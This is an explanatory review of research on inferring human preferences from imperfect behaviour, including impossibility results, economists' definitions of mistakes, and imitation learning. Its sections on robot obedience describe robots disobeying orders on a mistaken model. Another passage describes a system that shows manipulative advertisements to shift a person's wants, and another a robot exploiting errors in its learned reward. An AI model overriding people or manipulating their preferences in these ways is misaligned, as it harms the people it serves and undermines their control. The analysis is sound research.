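Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches the average of the possible true rewards, each weighted by its probability given the behaviour. They also prove that acting on this average gives the highest expected reward possible from the same evidence. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the labelled states (those with a known reward) cover the whole environment. It also assumes that new demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training examples.

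Suppose the training examples include many people who take the doughnut 80% of the time, and 60% of them prefer salad by 1 while the other 40% prefer doughnuts by 1.39. For anyone with this record, the network would learn to predict that salad is better by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.39 ≈ 0.04. It would order salad for all of them, which is the best single policy for the group but wrong for 40% of its members. The method gets the direction right for the majority only because the training examples included people's actual preferences.

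The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or carry an object to it. Scores measure average closeness to the goal over the whole attempt, where 1 means at the goal and 0 means no nearer than at the start. In one test, the demonstrations for the carrying task showed the arm reaching towards the goal without picking up the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or slightly below.

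In a harder test, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of the goal. The table shows how the results depended on the amount of training data.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

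The top row uses 12.8 million labelled states. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could collect enough data by hand for simple tasks such as reaching, but carrying needed far more. The network sometimes predicted high rewards for the wrong behaviour where the labelled states left gaps, and the robot learned to exploit these errors.

This method handled systematic errors better than random ones. If an arm reliably reaches for the mirror image of the goal, the network can learn the pattern and work out exactly where the goal is, but random movements lose information that more training can't recover. A method that assumes the teacher is noisily optimal would do worse with the mirrored reaching than with the random movements.

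Schwarzer and colleagues also reran the grid tests of Shah and colleagues with a version of their method that received the teacher's whole policy. It recovered nearly all the reward from all twelve teachers, and in every case matched or beat the algorithm that fits a planner on known rewards. Both used 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the result to not having to approximate the planner. If so, the discouraging result of 2019 had more to do with the network that approximated the planner than with the idea of learning people's errors. But all the teachers in both papers were simulated, and the method still needed known rewards.

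### Where known rewards could come from

In a game or a simulator, the rules define the reward function. In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign one, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. Elsewhere, the reward function is much harder to obtain. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Shah called the version of his method with known rewards "unrealistic in practice", though a good way to understand the idea.

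Partial knowledge of what people want is easier to find. Drivers don't want to hit obstacles, and Schwarzer and colleagues mention earlier work that used this fact to estimate how skilled a driver was. A driver who types a destination into a navigation system has stated a goal before pursuing it. Such examples could show how often people take wrong turnings, but they reveal little about trade-offs. Even when it's clear that the commuter wants to get home, the learner still needs to know how many minutes she would give up to avoid changing trains, and this preference is hard to separate from her errors.

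Another option is to ask people what they want or to watch how they react. Schwarzer and colleagues list occasional ratings, stated preferences and facial expressions as possible sources, and call the extension to such rewards an open problem. Answers and expressions are behaviour too, so a learner needs some model of how they relate to what the person wants. If the woman at the lunch counter says in the evening that she wants to eat salad, a designer could enter that as her known reward, but would again be assuming that her lunchtime choices are the mistake.

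### Whether the errors carry over

Even if the known rewards are reliable, the learner has to assume that people make the same errors in tasks where the rewards are unknown. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They find it reasonable for variations of one task, but expect people's biases to differ between tasks because people use rules of thumb suited to each.

The laboratory may also remove the cause of the error. Suppose the woman chooses between pictures of food on a screen for points, and the salad is worth 1 more than the doughnut. No real doughnut is in sight, so she picks the salad 73% of the time, as noisy optimality predicts with β at 1. A learner that fits her planner to these choices will conclude that her only errors are random. At the lunch counter it will infer that she prefers doughnuts by 1.39, the same result it would have reached without studying her errors.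 Supervised Reward Inference would be no safer, since its guarantee doesn't cover behaviour from a different distribution from its training data.

A person's errors on the same task can also change over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality assumes that each person's policy stays fixed. A planner fitted to a commuter's first month in a new city would include mistakes about the timetable that she no longer makes. A learner that kept using this planner would still treat her choices as errors after they had become deliberate.

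## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

The algorithms that learn a teacher's errors from data need either known rewards or an assumption that the teacher is nearly optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a better algorithm would need help of this kind. On their view, no amount of behaviour can show which of a person's actions are mistakes, even if we prefer the simplest explanation.

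### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner and a reward function, written (p, R), and allow the planner to be any rule. The pair explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they suppose that the learner knows π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

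If the woman who chooses between salad and doughnuts behaved without randomness, she would always choose salad when ordering the evening before and always take the doughnut at the counter. Her policy would cover only these two situations, and all the explanations in the table would fit it perfectly.

| What she wants | How she decides | What a machine should order for her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | Does the same whatever she wants | Anything |
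| 1 point for salad in the evening, 1 point for a doughnut at the counter | Always takes the action with the highest reward | Salad in the evening, a doughnut at the counter |
| −1 point for each of those choices, 0 for the others | Always takes the action with the lowest reward | A doughnut in the evening, salad at the counter |
| Salad in both situations | Chooses well unless food in sight tempts her | Salad |
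| Doughnuts in both situations | Chooses well unless good intentions sway her in advance | Doughnuts |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the planners in the top three rows indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy. They call the three pairs degenerate, and anyone can build them for any policy. The greedy pair uses a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so choosing the highest reward reproduces the behaviour. The anti-greedy pair makes those rewards negative and chooses the lowest, which produces the same behaviour. Her behaviour gives no reason to dismiss these three pairs and argue only about the bottom two rows, though most people would.

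A perfect teacher's behaviour is also ambiguous, but observing that teacher in enough different environments removes the ambiguity that matters. New environments don't help separate preferences from errors here, because the learner already knows what the person would do in them.

The same point appears in the likelihood that a Bayesian learner needs:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The learner can't compute this without P(p), its starting probabilities for the different ways people might decide. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

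### What a machine could lose

If every reward function remains possible, a machine that acts for the person can't guarantee a good result. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved for machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

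max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The reason is that a policy loses under −R whatever it gains under a reward function R. If R is the reward function with the widest gap, M, between the best policy and the worst, then the regrets of the machine's policy under R and −R add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

Suppose the food the woman prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. A machine that always orders salad loses nothing if she prefers salad, but 2 a day if she prefers doughnuts. A machine that alternates loses 1 a day on average either way, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

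This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely it is. A machine with some reason to think that she prefers salad can expect to do much better than the bound, but that reason has to come from a source other than her behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

Results like this are common in learning theory and usually do little harm. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, so scientists prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this approach, known as Occam's razor, does not work for inferring preferences.

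They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, to apply the first to the second, and it will produce the policy. So no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, a program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate pair. The greedy planner, for instance, is a short loop that looks for the largest number. It follows that

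K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where c is a small constant. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the complexity of (−p, −R) is within c of the complexity of (p, R). A person's true preferences and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

The proofs depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the program for the true pair might be a single character and the programs for all the other pairs very long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, which they define as a language in which the conversions above are short. How short they must be is a matter of intuition. The condition is mild, since ordinary programming languages seem to meet it, but it makes the result nearly true by definition.

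Two pairs that are "about equally simple" can also have very different prior probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its program, so if the double reversal takes 20 bits, the unreversed pair is about a million times more probable. The proofs therefore don't show that a learner which prefers simple explanations would choose a degenerate pair or a reversed one. That would require the true pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and support with informal arguments.

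Human biases are intricate. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. The true pair would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. One could then use the pair to calculate how far every choice falls short of the best one. The degenerate pairs make this calculation trivial. For example, the greedy planner never falls short.

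Another argument is that people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Any division of behaviour into preferences and errors would then reflect the culture and history of whoever made it, and the policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for making the division.

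Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one that describes a woman as indifferent in the evening and greedy at the counter.

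### Whether the true explanation might be the simplest

Critics can accept the proofs but dispute the conjecture. If a person's brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a set of wants, the shortest program for that behaviour might work the same way. If it does, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the true one, because each contains the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy would be to write the true planner and the true reward function. A search that started with the shortest programs would then find the true pair first.

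The informal arguments don't rule this out. The intricacy of human biases shows that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and what matters is how their complexity compares. The true pair does contain information missing from the policy, but so does every program that generates the policy, including the shortest. The long failure to find a recipe proves little, since physicists are still looking for a complete set of laws.

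Critics also suspect that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and degenerate explanations are possible there too, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

One answer is that physicists don't face the same problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No experiment will change their relative probability, but this has no practical importance, because scientists could use either theory. Two accounts of the woman's preferences can also make the same predictions, but a machine would order a different lunch depending on which account it used.

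This explains why a wrong choice would matter more for preferences than for physics. It doesn't show that a preference for simplicity would lead to the wrong choice, so the conjecture remains open. The critics' alternative is no better established, and it works only if the shortest description of a brain divides neatly into wants and a way of pursuing them. If the description has many interacting parts instead, someone will still have to decide which parts a machine should respect and which it should correct.

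### Doing better than the person

The same difficulty arises in the "easy goal inference problem", which does not depend on any theorem about program lengths. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. This is easier than the real problem, where data and computing power are limited, but it is still unsolved.

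A perfectly accurate model of the commuter who misjudges her connection would choose the direct train every evening, as she does. Predictive accuracy, which engineers normally use to choose between models, can't identify which parts of her behaviour a machine should discard to serve her better than she serves herself. The machine can improve on imitating her only if it has a model of her mistakes. Random noise may be a good enough model of the mistakes people make when driving across town, but it is much less plausible for people who design cities or run companies. A full description of how they depart from rationality might be as hard to write as a full description of how they behave.

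Progress in cognitive science might not settle the matter. A biologist asked what the human brain optimises might reasonably answer "reproductive success", which is not what most people mean by their preferences. The question may also have no definite answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people's preferences are constructed and that some of their values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If the woman forms a preference about lunch only when someone asks for her order, her two choices may not reflect a settled ranking that a learner could recover.

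A partial reply is that some decisions are better evidence than others. A hiker who steps back from a cliff edge wants to stay alive. If he misreads a difficult map the next day and ends up at the same edge, nobody concludes that he has changed his mind. A learner could give more weight to decisions that take little thought. That would help with errors caused by difficulty, such as the commuter's misjudgement of her connection, but not with the choice between a salad and a doughnut, which isn't difficult in this sense.

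### Evidence from inside the brain

The impossibility theorem concerns only what a planner does, but two planners can produce the same behaviour in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this decision.

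Alice's decision doesn't show which explanation is right, but her method of deciding would. Under one explanation, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above half. Under the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below half. A neuroscientist who could follow the calculation could tell which method she used.

It is hard to know what the parts of the calculation represent. Armstrong and Mindermann's two versions of Alice are computer programs whose variables have helpful names, but a brain has no such labels. Even a fully labelled brain might not be enough. Suppose one circuit in the woman's brain responds to the sight of a doughnut, another keeps track of her health, and both influence what she eats. Anatomy doesn't show which circuit to count as her preference and which as a source of error.

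### Why people agree about some mistakes

People often judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. They can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions". *Normative assumptions regret* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between pairs (p, R) that lead to the same policy. No observation could confirm such an assumption, so it is part of the definition of what a person wants rather than a method for discovering preferences that are already defined.

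Another essay, *Normative assumptions*, asks why almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias. It imagines three versions of the experiment. In the first, people hear a random number before they name a price. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them first. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast to the world. Even if people's offers change by the same amount in every version, the essay classes the effect of the random number as a bias, the reaction to a public insult as perfectly rational, and the reaction to a private insult as somewhere in between. Since the behaviour is the same, the classification depends on whether the influence seems like something a person could reasonably care about.

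A designer can build shared judgements of this kind into a learner instead of inventing assumptions. But these judgements are most reliable where the designer needs them least. Hardly anyone claims to enjoy paying prices close to random numbers, whereas many people would defend eating a doughnut.

### Regret, stated preferences and reflection

A designer who wants a more general rule might start with regret. *Normative assumptions regret* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and who says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If expressions of regret are accurate, this person values the sword more. They might still be irrational, for example if they want the sword, intend to hide this, and are very bad at lying. But if they also try to get the sword whenever they can, it becomes simpler to explain their behaviour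 by saying that they want the sword and are honest about it. Occam's razor can therefore be useful once the designer has made a normative assumption.

Regret is an unreliable guide to preferences in other settings. People who receive a present from a beloved relative say that they like it, whether or not they do. To correct for this, the learner would need a detailed account of when people express regret sincerely, which brings back much of the original problem. People can also regret opposite choices, since someone who regrets eating a doughnut on Monday may regret missing one on Friday. And a machine that relied on regret alone might try to minimise regret instead of giving people what they want.

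Asking people directly what they want covers many more situations, but people lie, leave things out and misunderstand themselves. A designer could train the learner to recognise unreliable answers, but the labels for the training examples would themselves be human answers. A person who is wrong about their own prejudices may also be wrong when asked whether their last statement was honest. *Normative assumptions* concludes that a definition of human values built from such answers would be of some use but would probably fail badly in unusual cases. It suggests that designers first identify the emotions and personal narratives that people consider important, then train the learner to interpret answers in the light of them.

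The learner could also give priority to judgements people make on reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard their own inconsistencies as errors. Participants first reported which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with payments that encouraged careful answers. They then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

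This is good evidence that some mistakes are mistakes by people's own standards. But rules of consistency constrain only how choices fit together, so the woman could become consistent by always eating salad or by always eating doughnuts. What people conclude on reflection also depends on what prompts them to reflect. The people in Slovic and Tversky's study who changed their minds did so after hearing an argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values.

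*Figuring out what Alice wants part I* treats all of these signals as ways of reaching the more basic fragments of mental models that people use to judge a situation, such as the thought "he's being silly". These fragments can contradict one another, so they have to be reconciled. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a later proposal that turns the fragments into simple preferences, each tied to its context, and sorts them by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones. The proposal then combines them from the top level down into a single utility function, and starting at the top is another normative assumption.

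Any set of assumptions is likely to leave a little probability on wrong explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could matter if a system can influence people. Suppose the system can show the woman advertisements that change what she buys. It is 95% sure that they merely override her judgement, in which case her lunches would be worth 0.18 to her with the advertisements and 0.2 without them. It sees a 5% chance that they give her a genuine new preference that is very easy to satisfy, which would make her lunches worth 1. The expected value with advertisements is 0.95 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.221, which is more than 0.2, so the system shows them. Because it can choose among many influences, it can look for the ones where a small doubt of this kind raises the expected value most.

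### How economists define a mistake

Economists met this problem when they began to use evidence of human error to evaluate policies. They had traditionally treated whatever people choose as best for them. If people choose differently depending on the circumstances, following that principle leads to conflicting advice.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep the principle but give up the idea that choices must reveal some underlying objective. They count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose someone will pay up to $10 for a bottle of wine after hearing a low number and up to $20 after hearing a high one. By this rule, buying the bottle for $8 is an improvement and buying it for $25 is not, but at $15 the rule does not rank buying against not buying.

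The rule can't produce circular rankings. If a woman never chose soup when salad was available, never chose a doughnut when soup was, and never chose salad when a doughnut was, she couldn't choose anything from a menu with all three. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule ranks more options without overruling some of the person's choices.

The drawback of the rule is that it often gives no answer. For example, it doesn't rank salad and doughnuts for a woman who orders one in the evening and takes the other at the counter. Applied literally to a noisily optimal teacher, who chooses each option occasionally, it would rank nothing.

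To get further, an analyst has to disregard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would do this when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice that is made in a suspect situation like this one and conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones. Neuroscience can help identify suspect situations. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that drug use damages the brain's ability to predict rewards when drug-related cues are present, which is a reason to rely on the choices addicts make when those cues are absent.

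Under this test, both of the woman's lunch choices count if seeing a doughnut only makes her want it more, without distorting what she expects from eating it. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people trust decisions made at a distance, when temptation is weak, while others think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Neither asking her in advance which choice to respect nor offering her a binding commitment would resolve this disagreement. Going by the more frequent choice could also mislead, since people may understand their options best in an unusual situation.

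Kőszegi and Rabin instead try to infer preferences and mistakes together. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, they argue that conventional economics already relies on assumptions that choices can't confirm. Someone who always shares money when they have the chance may enjoy giving, or they may share only to avoid guilt and would be happier without the chance. Their choices look the same either way. Asking whether they want the chance wouldn't help, because turning it down might make them feel just as guilty.

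Since some assumption is unavoidable, they look for one that hardly anyone would dispute. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, apply the method to a woman who bets on a fair coin:

1. They assume that how much she likes money doesn't depend on how the coin lands, so her bets reveal her beliefs.
2. They compare these beliefs with the true odds. After six heads in a row, she bets as if tails had a 55% chance, and after six tails as if it had 45%.
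3. They look for a theory that explains the error and applies elsewhere. Here it is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result which hasn't come up for a while is due.
4. They use the theory to interpret her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse. She thinks tails is likelier, so she must prefer blueberries.

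Someone who insisted that she was rational would have to say she enjoys betting on a change, and could then infer nothing about her taste in fruit. The assumption in step 1 is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because a strange enough set of preferences would produce the same bets. It is also very hard to doubt. The impossibility theorem shows that a learner needs an assumption of this kind, but it does not show that the assumption has to be controversial.

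The method works less well when a mistake has two plausible explanations. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and then asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she was unable to imagine the pain beforehand, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she still values her plan and lacks the self-control to carry it out. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can separate such theories by testing their other predictions. For example, a woman who also misjudges in other settings how she will feel later may well have misjudged the pain. But that inference assumes that the same weakness explains her behaviour in both cases, and a person can have more than one weakness.

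## The view that a system need not recover the teacher's preferences

The approaches described so far all try to find the teacher's reward function, which requires an assumption about the teacher's errors. A machine might be useful without finding it, either by copying what a competent person does or by taking orders and leaving the decisions to the person. Some researchers argue that there is no fixed reward function to find, so machines should follow agreed standards of conduct. These proposals all rely less on the near-optimality assumption, but each has drawbacks.

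### Copying what the teacher does

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to copy someone, trains a model on pairs of situations and actions to predict what the teacher would do next. It uses no reward function and no theory of how the teacher decides. Its weakness is that small errors build up. A cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the kerb ends up in positions the teacher was never in, so it has no examples to follow and may drift further.

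Abbeel and Ng match the teacher's results instead of each separate action. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. Let w be the list of weights, and μ(π) the discounted feature totals that a policy π collects on average. The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). If the apprentice's totals are within ε of the teacher's, and w has a length (norm) of at most 1, then

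|w·μ(apprentice) − w·μ(teacher)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(apprentice) − μ(teacher)‖ ≤ ε

The inequality holds for every such w, so the apprentice doesn't need to know the weights. The teacher doesn't have to be optimal either, because the inequality compares the apprentice's policy with the teacher's, not with the optimal one.

To find a policy with the right totals, the algorithm builds up a collection:

1. It starts with any policy.
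2. It looks for the weights under which the teacher beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is larger than ε, it adds the best policy for those weights to the collection and repeats step 2.
4. Otherwise it stops, and mixes the collected policies in the proportions that bring their totals closest to the teacher's.

The woman at the lunch counter prefers salad by 1 unit but takes the doughnut 80% of the time. With the two foods as features, the algorithm collects two policies, "always salad" and "always doughnut", and mixes them in a ratio of one to four. By imitating her, the apprentice repeats her errors and loses an average of 0.8 units a day, as she does. This is less than the full unit that a machine assuming noisy optimality would lose, because the apprentice does not rely on a wrong theory of her errors.

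The guarantee also needs enough demonstrations to estimate the teacher's totals. For k features and a failure probability of δ, Abbeel and Ng prove that this many are enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

With ten features, a γ of 0.9 and 95% confidence, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward. Fewer may be enough in practice.

The list of features matters more, because if it contains only minutes, an apprentice could match the commuter's 50-minute direct journey with a 50-minute route that has three changes. But Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from the weighted sum of the features by at most some amount in any state, the apprentice's extra loss is at most proportional to that amount.

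### Doing better than the teacher

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that an apprentice who matches the teacher's totals will also do "almost as badly" as the teacher. Their own method looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the teacher under the least favourable weights:

max over π, min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ(teacher) ]

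The weights must be zero or positive and sum to 1, so the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it matters. Apart from estimation errors, the resulting policy is never worse than the teacher's, and it is certain to be better if some policy beats the teacher on every feature. The labels "good" and "bad" contain enough information that the method works even without a teacher, by choosing the policy with the best worst case.

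Suppose a newcomer goes home by a route that takes 55 minutes and has two changes. If the designer knows that fewer minutes and fewer changes are both better, the 46-minute route with one change is an improvement however the two are weighted. That knowledge doesn't show whether the commuter on the direct train should switch, because the other route would save her four minutes but add a change. She may already be right, so the apprentice stays on the direct train. At the lunch counter, the designer would have to label either salad or doughnuts as the good option, which would assume the answer.

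Another way to surpass the teacher is to learn from demonstrations that someone has ranked. Schwarzer and colleagues describe work by Brown and colleagues (2020) on learning from preferences over suboptimal demonstrations. A reward function that fits such a ranking also assigns scores to behaviour that nobody demonstrated. For example, if someone ranks journeys of 50, 55 and 60 minutes from best to worst, a learner may infer that shorter is better and look for one that takes 46 minutes. This works only if the ranking is right and the trend continues beyond the best demonstration. If the shorter journeys also had fewer changes, the learner can't tell which difference mattered.

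A later version automates the ranking by adding random noise to synthetic demonstrations and treating the noisier ones as worse. This is reasonable if the teacher's behaviour is better than chance in every respect that matters. The woman at the lunch counter does worse than chance, because she eats salad one day in five and choosing at random would have her eat it every second day. The method would therefore rank the lunches with more salad lower and infer that she prefers doughnuts.

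These methods are consistent with the lesson of the easy goal inference problem, which is that doing better than a person requires some account of the person's mistakes. Without such an account, an imitator can improve only if the teacher improves, as with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' copying observer.

### Taking orders, and departing from them

An obedient machine leaves the decision to the person, who may decide badly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot could gain by sometimes disobeying. In each round of the model, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions. The robot knows the features of every action but not how much weight the person gives each feature. It learns about these weights from the orders, and may take a different action. Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward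 it earns compared with following every order.

They prove that if the person is noisily optimal and the robot's model is correct, the best robot acts on the average of the possible weights, given all the orders so far. In expectation, this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose another woman also prefers salad by 1 unit but is merely careless, and orders it 73% of the time. A robot that has learned her taste brings salad every day, which is better for her than obeying by an average of 0.27 units a day.

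When people err more, the robot has more to gain in the end from learning their preferences, but it takes longer to gain it because each order is weaker evidence. As the robot learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows an order only when the order is the best action. An uncertain robot defers because an order can still change its estimate of the person's preferences, but after hundreds of orders, one more hardly affects that estimate.

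### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot with a wrong model also becomes confident, and then stops deferring. Suppose the robot takes lunch orders from the woman tempted by doughnuts and assumes her choices are noisily optimal. If she orders salad after ten typical lunches, the robot's odds that she prefers doughnuts fall only from 460:1 to about 126:1, so it brings her a doughnut anyway. An obedient robot would have brought salad one day in five, so she loses 0.2 units a day through the robot's disobedience. Milli and colleagues call this kind of loss "rebellion regret".

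The simulations did not include temptation, but they tested two other errors in the robot's model. One was a wrong value for the rationality parameter β. This makes no difference to a robot that acts on the single most likely set of weights, because a different β only rescales them. It can mislead a robot that averages over possible weights, because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh the robot's initial beliefs. The averaging robot is therefore less robust to this error, although it performs best when the model is correct.

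The other mistake was a wrong list of features. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but would still eventually gain the full advantage. A robot whose list left out relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that followed every order.

Suppose a robot chooses among three routes by weighing only travel time and the number of changes. The first route takes 40 minutes with no changes, the second takes 50 minutes with one change, and the third takes 60 minutes with two. No weights make the second route better than both the others. If a passenger orders the second route because its stations have lifts, the robot will not obey, however often the passenger asks.

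Orders like this can also warn a robot that its list of features may be incomplete. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether each one, taken by itself, could be the best action under some weights. If too many could not, the robot treated its list as incomplete and kept obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

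However, the test would not detect temptation. Ordering a doughnut makes sense for someone who likes doughnuts, so the robot would find nothing wrong with its model. It is safer to err on the side of obedience, as Milli and colleagues recommend for the time being. The woman is then no worse off than her own choices would make her, but the robot can't help her choose better.

Researchers continue to study robots that refuse orders, including those that refuse for moral reasons. *When Robots Say No* (2025), for instance, presents a benchmark for "ethical disobedience".

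### Whether there is a fixed reward function to find

Milli and colleagues' robot may be unsure of the person's weights, but the model assumes that those weights exist and do not change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds the same assumption in much other safety work, including proposals to make AI systems accept correction or shutdown.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives several arguments against making the teacher's preferences the target of inference. One is that a preference records how someone ranks two options but not why. Two commuters may both avoid changing trains, one because of a bad knee and the other because she likes to read without interruption. If the railway replaces the stairs at the junction with a ramp, only the first has a reason to reconsider. A learner that knows their choices but not their reasons can't predict this difference.

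The paper proposes a three-step model of decisions. A person evaluates the options by several values, weighs those values against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not consider the two equally good.

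Noisy optimality can't represent a person's inability to compare two options, because it gives every option a number. If people who couldn't compare two countries chose each half the time, a learner would infer that the two were worth exactly the same. It would then predict that a small improvement in one, such as slightly better pay, would lead people to favour it. But a person who can't compare freedom with security may be just as torn after the improvement.

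Preferences also change. People adapt to what is available to them, learn what they enjoy, and sometimes set out to acquire a taste or a new way of life. If the change comes from learning, a system could aim for what the person would want if they were better informed. But a change may leave someone no better or worse informed, and then this rule gives no way to choose between the earlier preferences and the later ones. Serving whatever the person wants now could lead a system to shift those wants, as with the advertisements in Armstrong and Mindermann's example.

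These arguments are strongest for a general-purpose assistant that helps someone for years. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts reward functions for narrow tasks in which people readily make trade-offs, such as buying groceries and planning journeys. A system that only had to choose the commuter's train could reasonably use a reward function, though it would still need the right model of her errors.

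### Standards in place of preferences

The paper argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and are negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. A personal assistant should act as a good assistant would. It should not claim to be certain of what the person wants, and it should leave hard choices to them while keeping them informed. It should also let their values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

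An assistant of this kind could tell the woman at the lunch counter that her evening orders differ from what she chooses there, and ask what she would like it to do. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem doesn't prevent this, because the assistant doesn't have to decide which choice is the mistake.

According to the paper, developers already do something similar when they train language models on human ratings, although they describe it as learning preferences. The raters usually judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness, not what they would want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this interpretation but objects that the ratings don't update as users and the world change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat different people's preferences as if they were alike.

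Standards can also conflict with what people ask for. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows the standards of a role to override preferences in some circumstances, and discusses drawing up principles through public deliberation. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. It proposes aligning AI with what people want from it on reflection, such as accuracy instead of flattery.

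### Learning standards from fallible people

One objection is that standards come from people too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concedes that even a formal theory of moral reasoning must ultimately be checked against human judgements, which can be systematically wrong. If most raters fail to notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system that learns from the majority will miss it too. The paper suggests giving more weight to the people whom the harm affects most. That may well be right, but it requires a normative assumption about whose judgement counts.

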